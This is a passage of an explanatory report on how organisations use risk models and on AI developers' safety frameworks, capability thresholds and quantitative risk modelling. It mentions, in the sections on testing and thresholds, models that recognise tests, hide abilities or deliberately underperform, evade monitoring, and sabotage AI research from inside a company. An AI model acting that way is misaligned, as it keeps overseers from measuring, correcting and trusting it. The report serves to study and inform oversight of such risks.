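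A risk register, which lists an organisation's hazards and rates each for likelihood and severity, can be useful as evidence after an accident. Investigators ask whether managers had a procedure for spotting hazards, and a register with dates and signatures shows that they did, even if the ratings never affected the maintenance budget. Power warned that such "auditable trails of documentation" encourage people to avoid responsibility through formal compliance and distract them from the hazards themselves.

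A register can also be used against its owners as proof that they knew of a hazard, a problem that scoring newborns also raised in New Zealand. An organisation that keeps a register mainly for its defence therefore has a reason not to rate any hazard highly unless it can record some action beside it. A register full of middling ratings may be a sign of this, though the organisation may also just be fairly safe.

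Power did not blame individuals, since avoiding blame is rational for each of them. One of his examples was university references for students, which he thought had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to make their own checks. The lecture relies on examples like this, and Power called his review of 20 years of accountancy magazines "impressionistic". The lecture makes a good case that defensive record-keeping exists, but does not measure how much of risk management it accounts for.

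### Models that earn a publication

University researchers often build a model in order to publish a paper. They can publish a new model without help from anyone outside the team, whereas persuading a hospital to install it can take years and may yield nothing to publish. These incentives would produce many new models and little follow-up, which is the pattern among published clinical models.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, found 928 studies of clinical prediction models in the main US registry of clinical research. Of these, 704 (76%) aimed to develop a new model. Only 252 of the 704 mentioned validating it in the same study, and fewer than half of those specified a method.

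The same team had earlier found signs of what it calls "AUC-hacking". Too many published models have an area under the curve (AUC) just above 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, which are arbitrary thresholds for a good model. A researcher whose model scores 0.69 might raise it to 0.70 by handling the missing data differently, which would improve the chances of publication without benefiting patients.

But researchers cannot count on publication either. White and colleagues estimate that researchers published results from only about 27% of the registered studies within ten years of starting them. Some of the rest may have gone unpublished because the model performed poorly, which fits the idea that researchers were aiming for a paper, but others may have run short of data or money. The study also cannot show that researchers neglect adoption, because it excluded trials of models in patients' care.

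### Models that satisfy a supervisor

Banking regulators wrote a rule against building models only for compliance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, allows approved banks to use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates how likely each grade is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Lower estimates reduce the capital required, so a bank could gain from a model that understates risk, even if its own lending staff never consult it.

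The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006) explains the rule that rating systems a bank designs only to qualify for the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach "are not acceptable", and that the ratings must play an essential role in approving loans and managing risk. The committee reasoned that a bank that relies on its ratings has its own reason to keep them accurate. If the ratings go only to the regulator, few people inside the bank will care whether they are right.

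Suppose a bank tells its supervisor that a group of borrowers has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, but its loan officers set interest rates as if 5% will default. The difference may be legitimate, because the committee accepts that prices can reflect the whole life of a loan, and a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 4.9% over five years (1 − 0.99⁵). If the loans last only one year, this explanation fails, and the supervisor has reason to suspect that the bank uses the lower figure only for reporting to it.

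The committee expects banks to use the ratings in planning, lending and internal reporting. Reporting is the weakest evidence of use, since a report can circulate without changing any loans. Banks must also document this use, so the test can itself generate the kind of defensive records that Power described. The committee partly guards against this by asking for evidence that people inside the bank have challenged the estimates. The Basel Committee's current guidance, *Credit risk* (2026), keeps the test. The rule shows that supervisors consider the temptation real, but it does not show how many banks have given in to it.

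### How to test the view

Someone with access to an organisation's files can look for similar evidence about any risk-prioritisation model.

| Check | Result that suggests another purpose | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the dates of the score and the decision | The score regularly comes after the decision | Staff may have seen a draft |
| Look for choices that a score reversed | The score often disagreed with staff's plans and never changed them | Staff may have considered it and had good reasons to reject it |
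| See who receives the output | It goes only to an auditor, funder or journal | Decision-makers may hear the results informally |
| Look for internal complaints about wrong scores | There are none | The scores may be accurate |

Reversals should be counted as a share of the cases in which the score disagreed with staff. Suppose a hospital replaces ten machines a year. Its managers draft a list in March, receive the safety team's scores and approve a final list in April. Over four years they draft 40 replacements. The scores put 28 of them among the ten riskiest machines of their year, and so disagree with the managers about the other 12. If all 12 stayed on the final lists, the scores changed nothing. If the scores had agreed with all 40 choices, no one could tell from the absence of reversals whether managers paid attention to them.

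A lack of reversals shows that managers did not follow the score, but not why. They may distrust it, or think it ranks the wrong thing. The dates when scores are produced and the people who receive them are better evidence of the model's purpose. If the safety team finishes its scores every May, after the hospital has ordered the machines, and sends them only to the insurer, the scores were very probably not meant for choosing machines. The evidence would be stronger still if the team stopped scoring as soon as the insurer stopped asking for scores.

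### A US list of critical infrastructure

Different people receive the US government's list of its most important infrastructure for different reasons. Under a 2007 law, officials update and rank the list each year. It covers assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. CISA, which also publishes the list of exploited software flaws, now runs the programme.

In interviews for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, nine of the 12 CISA officials asked about the programme and all 10 stakeholders from the infrastructure sectors questioned its relevance and usefulness. Stakeholders regarded cyberattacks as among their most common threats, but said that the list did not reflect them. It also missed dependencies, such as a hospital's need for water, which would force it to evacuate if a hurricane cut off the supply.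 One official said that the water sector generally disregarded the list. States are supposed to nominate assets, but from 2017 no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent nominations or updates in any one year.

Although the people who protected the water supply ignored the list, the government used it to inform the award of preparedness grants to states. An agency that is legally required to produce the list, and has a grant programme that draws on it, has reason to keep producing it whatever the water companies think. The low participation is puzzling, however, because more states would presumably have nominated their assets if the list had a large influence on grants.

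GAO blamed outdated criteria and a lack of input from states, and recommended improving both. It did not accuse anyone of keeping the list for show. In 2013 it had reported that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had started ranking assets purely by the consequences of losing them. A water company worried about hackers also needs to know how likely an attack is and how well its defences would hold, so the list may simply have lacked the information its users needed. But GAO also found in 2013 that the department had not identified how the change affected those users. That is easier to understand if helping them make decisions was not the department's main concern.

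CISA has explained why people did not use one of its models by saying it was built for a different purpose. In 2019 it published a framework of 55 functions vital to the country, such as supplying water. Most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed were not involved with the framework, did not know about it or were unsure of its goals. CISA officials replied that people with local duties were the least likely to know about it, because it was meant to improve the analysis of national risks. The agency had used it for this purpose when analysing the effects of COVID-19 on infrastructure. However, CISA had no available plan setting out what the framework was meant to achieve, so outsiders could not check this explanation against the original aim.

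### Display and use together

One reply to this view is that an organisation can use the same model both to impress people and to make decisions. In *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, Langley (1991) studied three organisations and concluded that analysis and negotiation are closely linked. People who have to persuade others may need more analysis. A safety manager may commission a ranking mainly to persuade a sceptical board, but if the board then pays for repairs, the ranking has changed a decision. However, the data in Langley's later MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, suggest that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which may have limited effect on what they decide.

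Building a model can also help people who never follow its ranking. An LSE article on the documents of risk management points out that a risk is only a possibility, so nobody can see or manage it until someone represents it. Scoring makes people state assumptions that they would otherwise keep to themselves. Suppose two engineers rate the chance of a flooded basement at 1 and 4 out of 5. They compare notes and find that only one of them assumed the backup pump worked, so they test the pump and replace it. The flood may rank twentieth on a list that nobody reads again, but the exercise has still prevented some damage. Power thought scenario analysis, in which people work through possible futures, was similarly valuable for stimulating the imagination rather than for prediction.

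This benefit goes mainly to the people who take part, so an organisation that buys a finished model or leaves the scoring to a consultant may get little of it. It also does not justify updating the scores for years after people have stopped discussing them. Claiming this benefit is an easy way to excuse a model that failed, so anyone who claims it should be able to name an assumption that changed or a check that followed.

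Motive is harder to establish than either of these benefits. Few organisations would record that they wanted a model for show, and a file can be identical whether the person who compiled it was careful or only wanted to look careful. The people involved may also want different things, as Pennsylvania's legislators and judges did with the sentencing tool. Purposes can also change. According to Power, auditors first applied the idea of audit risk to errors in a client's accounts, and later extended it to their own losses. If builders wrote down beforehand which decision a model was for and who would make it, reviewers could later compare this with what happened.

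## How AI developers decide what to test before a release

Some developers of large AI models write down beforehand what decisions their tests will inform. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, a body that major US technology companies formed in 2023, describes the frameworks as guidelines on when to test for dangerous abilities and how the results connect to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

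AI developers use a form of triage to decide what to test before a release. A company picks a few risks to track and decides which of its models need a full assessment. It starts with simple tests, moves on to more demanding ones, and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Someone then decides whether to release the model. A risk that the company leaves out at the start gets no test later, so early mistakes are hard to correct.

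Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but two laws now refer to them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving regulators a framework that meets set criteria. It is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. Since a company there can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to keep them vague.

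### The short list of risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated 15 April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI chose the three risk categories because they met five criteria. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) lists these as plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The criteria determine which risks are included but do not rank them, whereas some expert surveys of AI risks try to. They also exclude some large harms. Widespread loss of good jobs could be severe, but it would probably happen gradually and governments could respond. Requiring risks to be measurable is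 practical because a company cannot test for something it has no way to measure, but a serious risk can be hard to measure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

| Area | What an AI system at the threshold could do |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one |
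| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Do the work of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit |
| Sabotage by a misaligned system | Plausibly use its access and autonomy to make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replace large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed up their work |

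OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which risks belong on the list. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's thresholds covers them. Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, while OpenAI's framework treats AI "going rogue" as a subject for research rather than systematic testing. Both lists therefore depend on judgement as well as evidence about which risks are worst.

Both companies say they keep their lists short partly to stay focused. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Anthropic wants its policy to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic currently applies the automated research threshold only to AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess than other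 fields and partly because faster AI progress could bring all the other threats sooner.

Limited staff time is another reason to keep the list of risks short. Anthropic used to run a full round of tests every three months, and found that this schedule led its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A longer list of risks would put the same pressure on its staff.

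Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's list with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests some testing in three categories and none in the other 21, which include discrimination, fraud and environmental harm. It does request research on three of those 21. Testing is also partial within the three categories it covers. For example, the weapons category includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, but the framework requests no tests for either.

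Counting categories is a crude way to judge whether OpenAI chose well, because it gives environmental harm the same weight as weapons that could kill thousands. A company may also test for discrimination or fraud under other policies. Still, the comparison shows that a good result under the framework does not mean a model is safe in general.

The paper also concludes that the framework "demands" no testing. The paper grades a policy's wording by how far it constrains people, and uses "demands" only for constraints that nobody can work around. A voluntary policy can hardly meet that standard, and the researchers themselves remark that the framework is materially no more than a PDF file. Their evidence about who can waive the tests matters more, because it concerns what the text allows a particular person to do.

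Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the gap is therefore not due to the difficulty of the subject. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate the current version of Anthropic's policy.

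Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. They started from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for finding new ones. The benchmark used to score them also calls for risk modelling, which means tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each is. This can reveal that a company has left out a dangerous path, but only if the company does it before settling its list of risks or is willing to reopen the list.

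Legal requirements may lengthen developers' lists of risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the company's Preparedness Framework. An earlier version of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for it before dropping the category. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Manipulation may therefore get more attention in documents for regulators than in release decisions, much as banks could keep one set of risk ratings for their supervisors and another for their loan officers.

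### Which models get a full assessment

AI developers release too many models and versions to examine them all in equal depth. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it promises this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

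The policy requires the analysis if a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one analysed, but it gives no figure and leaves that judgement to Anthropic. Because the comparison is with the last analysed model, a series of small improvements that Anthropic doesn't analyse can eventually add up to a gap that is hard to call insignificant.

Anthropic's earlier policy, in effect from October 2024, called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or had six months of improvements since its main training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for more efficient training methods, so a model trained with three times the operations and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

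### Training compute as a first filter

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. A developer can count operations before running any tests, and outsiders find the count harder to dispute than a judgement about what the model can do.

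Suppose a company trained its last model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and its new one with 5 × 10^25, using methods three times as efficient.

| Rule | Does the new model meet it? |
|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Yes |
| California: more than 10^26 operations | No |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy: four times the effective compute | Yes, because 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy: "significantly more capable" | Anthropic decides |

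The legal thresholds determine which duties apply, and a company may test more models than the law covers. But the example shows that a threshold based on raw compute can miss a large improvement.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that quotes the article as adding that many models used "considerably less". A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

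California's threshold therefore doesn't cover most of a leading developer's releases in 2026. The EU's threshold covers any of them that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many did, because "considerably less" could mean half of 10^26 or a twentieth of it.

*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that Anthropic had treated a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended lowering this to 10^25 for models from large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

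David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27. Kaplan's disclosure two days later weakens this comparison, since some frontier Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount. Lawmakers could address the separate concern about costs by exempting small companies, as Anthropic's proposal appears to do by applying only to large ones.

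Other single measures can mislead in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan replied that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests.

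| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only the first stage might push them to rely more on the second. He suggested combining ability scores taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the company. This combination would be harder to game, but some of it is available only after the company has paid to train the model.

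### Screening tests and deeper tests

The first tests of a model's dangerous abilities are usually automated, such as questions or programming tasks that a computer can mark. They are cheap enough to repeat on each new version. If the model does badly, the company can reasonably conclude that the model is far from the threshold and skip the expensive tests, provided that the model did not deliberately underperform and had a fair chance to do well.

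In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. Allowing several attempts can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution, the probability of getting at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate how useful the model could be to an attacker willing to keep trying.

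Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to show a safety margin its policy then required. The margin was meant to ensure that the tests would give a warning before a later model reached the threshold. Anthropic now makes rough predictions instead, because it found that its methods could not give a confident figure. It also dropped a rule to spend a set share of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, reasoning that specific methods go out of date.

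These admissions are unusually frank, and most of the lapses were minor. They show that a precise rule lets both outsiders and the company notice when the company has fallen short. Weak testing is harder to identify if the policy requires only tests that match attackers' likely efforts.

Deeper tests are meant to measure what a person could do with the model's help. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum's report, novices attempt a core sequence of steps in a simulated biological attack. Only some have access to the model, and the testers measure how much it raises the success rate.

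Suppose 40 novices take part in a trial, and half of them use the model. Four of the 20 without it succeed (20%), as do eight of the 20 with it (40%). The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The model might not help at all, or it might help a great deal. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and the company may want to release the model in a few weeks.

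Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limitations of its sabotage assessment, including that models may recognise tests more often and have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. More testing of the same kind would not solve this problem, because a model that hides an ability in one test could hide it in the next.

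Anthropic chooses which tests to run, but its policy requires it to publish the results and other evidence in each Risk Report, apart from material it redacts. OpenAI's leadership decides how much money and staff to give to testing under its framework. Neither arrangement guarantees that a worrying screening result will lead to a deeper test.

### Has the model crossed the threshold?

A cut-off in a medical model is a number, so anyone with the score can see which side of it a patient is on, but most capability thresholds are descriptions, and staff have to judge whether the test results fit them. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to "significantly" helping people with basic training. In the trial with 40 novices, the success rate rose from 20% to 40%, and careful readers could disagree about whether that is significant help.

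Anthropic's attempt to define one threshold more precisely shows how hard this is. The threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. A dramatic speed-up means that progress in a year is double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means growing about 81-fold (9 × 9), as much as in two ordinary years.

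In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI-driven acceleration isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also give ninefold, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is a weaker sign of runaway acceleration. A critic could reply that the company would by then depend heavily on AI to do its research, which is part of why reaching the threshold is worrying.

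Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and it changed the threshold for new biological weapons in May. Revising a definition that does not work is sensible, but a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and argued that outsiders need a log of changes to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them. Anthropic publishes such a log and includes its reasons.

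When the evidence is unclear, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

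OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the critical level, the highest in its framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary.

Treating a threshold as crossed whenever nobody can rule it out is cautious, and it suits harms that a company could not undo. But if tests can no longer rule it out for any new model, every new model will count as having crossed the threshold. It will then no longer help the company decide which models need the most attention, and the company will have to rely on its safeguards.

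### Safeguards

A framework works best if the company decides in advance which safeguards a given result calls for. A company might decide that if access to a model raises novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points, it will not release the model until skilled testers need at least 100 hours to get past its filters. Staff could then check both numbers. But both thresholds would still be arbitrary unless somebody had worked out how much harm to expect with those filters in place and how much the company was prepared to accept.

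Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. This was especially true for loss of control, where most described open research questions.

For known weapons, Anthropic promises in its policy to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, checks on trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic expects these protections to prevent a significant increase in the danger from individuals and small teams, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

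Anthropic's commitments become weaker as the threat gets more serious. For new types of weapon, it recommends that all developers have security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse a model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An assessment can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold without obliging Anthropic to meet the standard it recommends for such models.

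### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and can accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. Under the framework, the leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. Coggins and colleagues read this as allowing the chief executive to bypass the tests altogether.

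The clause has a reasonable purpose, since an advisory group that never reported could hold up a release forever. But a deadline, after which the leadership could act, could achieve the same result. As written, the clause sets no minimum evidence that the chief executive must see first. The wording also doesn't show how often anyone has used this power.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any releases that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

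Few other companies have an executive responsible for managing these risks. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on this measure, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

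Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the company has redacted important parts of the public version. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so their review can arrive after the chief executive has approved the report. For now, this makes it easier for reviewers to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

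Even a prompt decision about release may come too late for some risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes growing risks from developing and testing models inside the company before release. A system that could help sabotage AI research would have its best opportunity inside the company. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use, and Kaplan has proposed that developers wait a while before using a new model to help build its successor.

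## Why numerical rankings of AI risks stay outside release decisions

A capability threshold describes what an AI system can do. It doesn't show how much harm to expect from releasing the system, or whether a company's testers should spend more time on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. Researchers have tried to answer both questions with numbers. Some ask experts how likely each AI risk is to end in catastrophe, and others build risk models that turn a test score into an estimate of damage in dollars.

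Companies still use thresholds to make release decisions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to add several together. The builders of the rankings and risk models describe how developers and regulators could use them but don't report that any has. This is weak evidence that they go unused, because a company could rank its risks internally without saying so publicly.

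### What 272 experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Coggins and colleagues had used to examine OpenAI's list. Its ranking comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

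For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. Under pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was between 5% and 10% for the rest.

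The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
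| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first of the five from the last, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the study gives little reason to rank any one of them first.

Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as a summary of what the panel believed, not as calibrated estimates of how often such events happen. They chose 10% only as a reference line, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The scale puts a loss of $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths. An expert who foresees very expensive cybercrime and one who foresees a pandemic can therefore give the same answer, so a figure of 21% is not the chance of a million deaths. The 18 risks also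 cannot be combined as if they were independent. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but the team did not ask about this combined chance and thinks that catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do, which could push some risks up the list. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was 20th by severity. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record.

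The team offers the ranking to researchers, policymakers and industry leaders. It is more suited to a government or charity choosing which problems to work on than to a company deciding whether to release one system. A company cannot test a single AI system for competitive dynamics or concentration of power, which depend on how companies and states behave. The figures also cover the risk from all AI systems over five years, while the company needs to know how much risk its own system would add.

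The team also did not ask which risks people can reduce. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points with pragmatic mitigations, but the researchers cannot tell whether a large fall means that a risk is easier to reduce or only that it started higher. A funder with a limited budget needs to know which risks are easier to reduce as much as it needs the ranking.

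A developer also could not easily use the figures to meet its legal duties. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts. Many such events would fall below the panel's top level.

### From a test score to expected damage

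Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to estimate what a particular level of AI ability would add. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, criminals break into a small business through software it exposes to the internet, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The method has six steps:

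1. Choose the scenario. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives hundreds of possibilities. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI.
2. Split it into parts. Yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The team divides the chance of success into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if the criminals get through every stage.
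3. Set a baseline. The team estimates each number for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and an expert reviews the estimates. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three.
4. Choose the tests. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws, and put the tasks in order of difficulty.
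5. Link test scores to the parts. Nine cybersecurity experts answered questions of the form: if this is the hardest task an AI system can solve, how likely are criminals who have it to get through this stage? They gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.
6. Simulate. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's estimates and multiplies the values together. Many repetitions give the expected damage per year and a range around it.

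A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks each year | 200 | 450 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
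| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $270 million |

The expected damage nearly triples even though no estimated input rises by more than a quarter. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way, so a modest error in each can produce a large error in the total.

In seven of the nine real scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Human experts rated only the attack on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude simulate five cybersecurity experts. When both groups rated the same scenario, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' answers sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's did.

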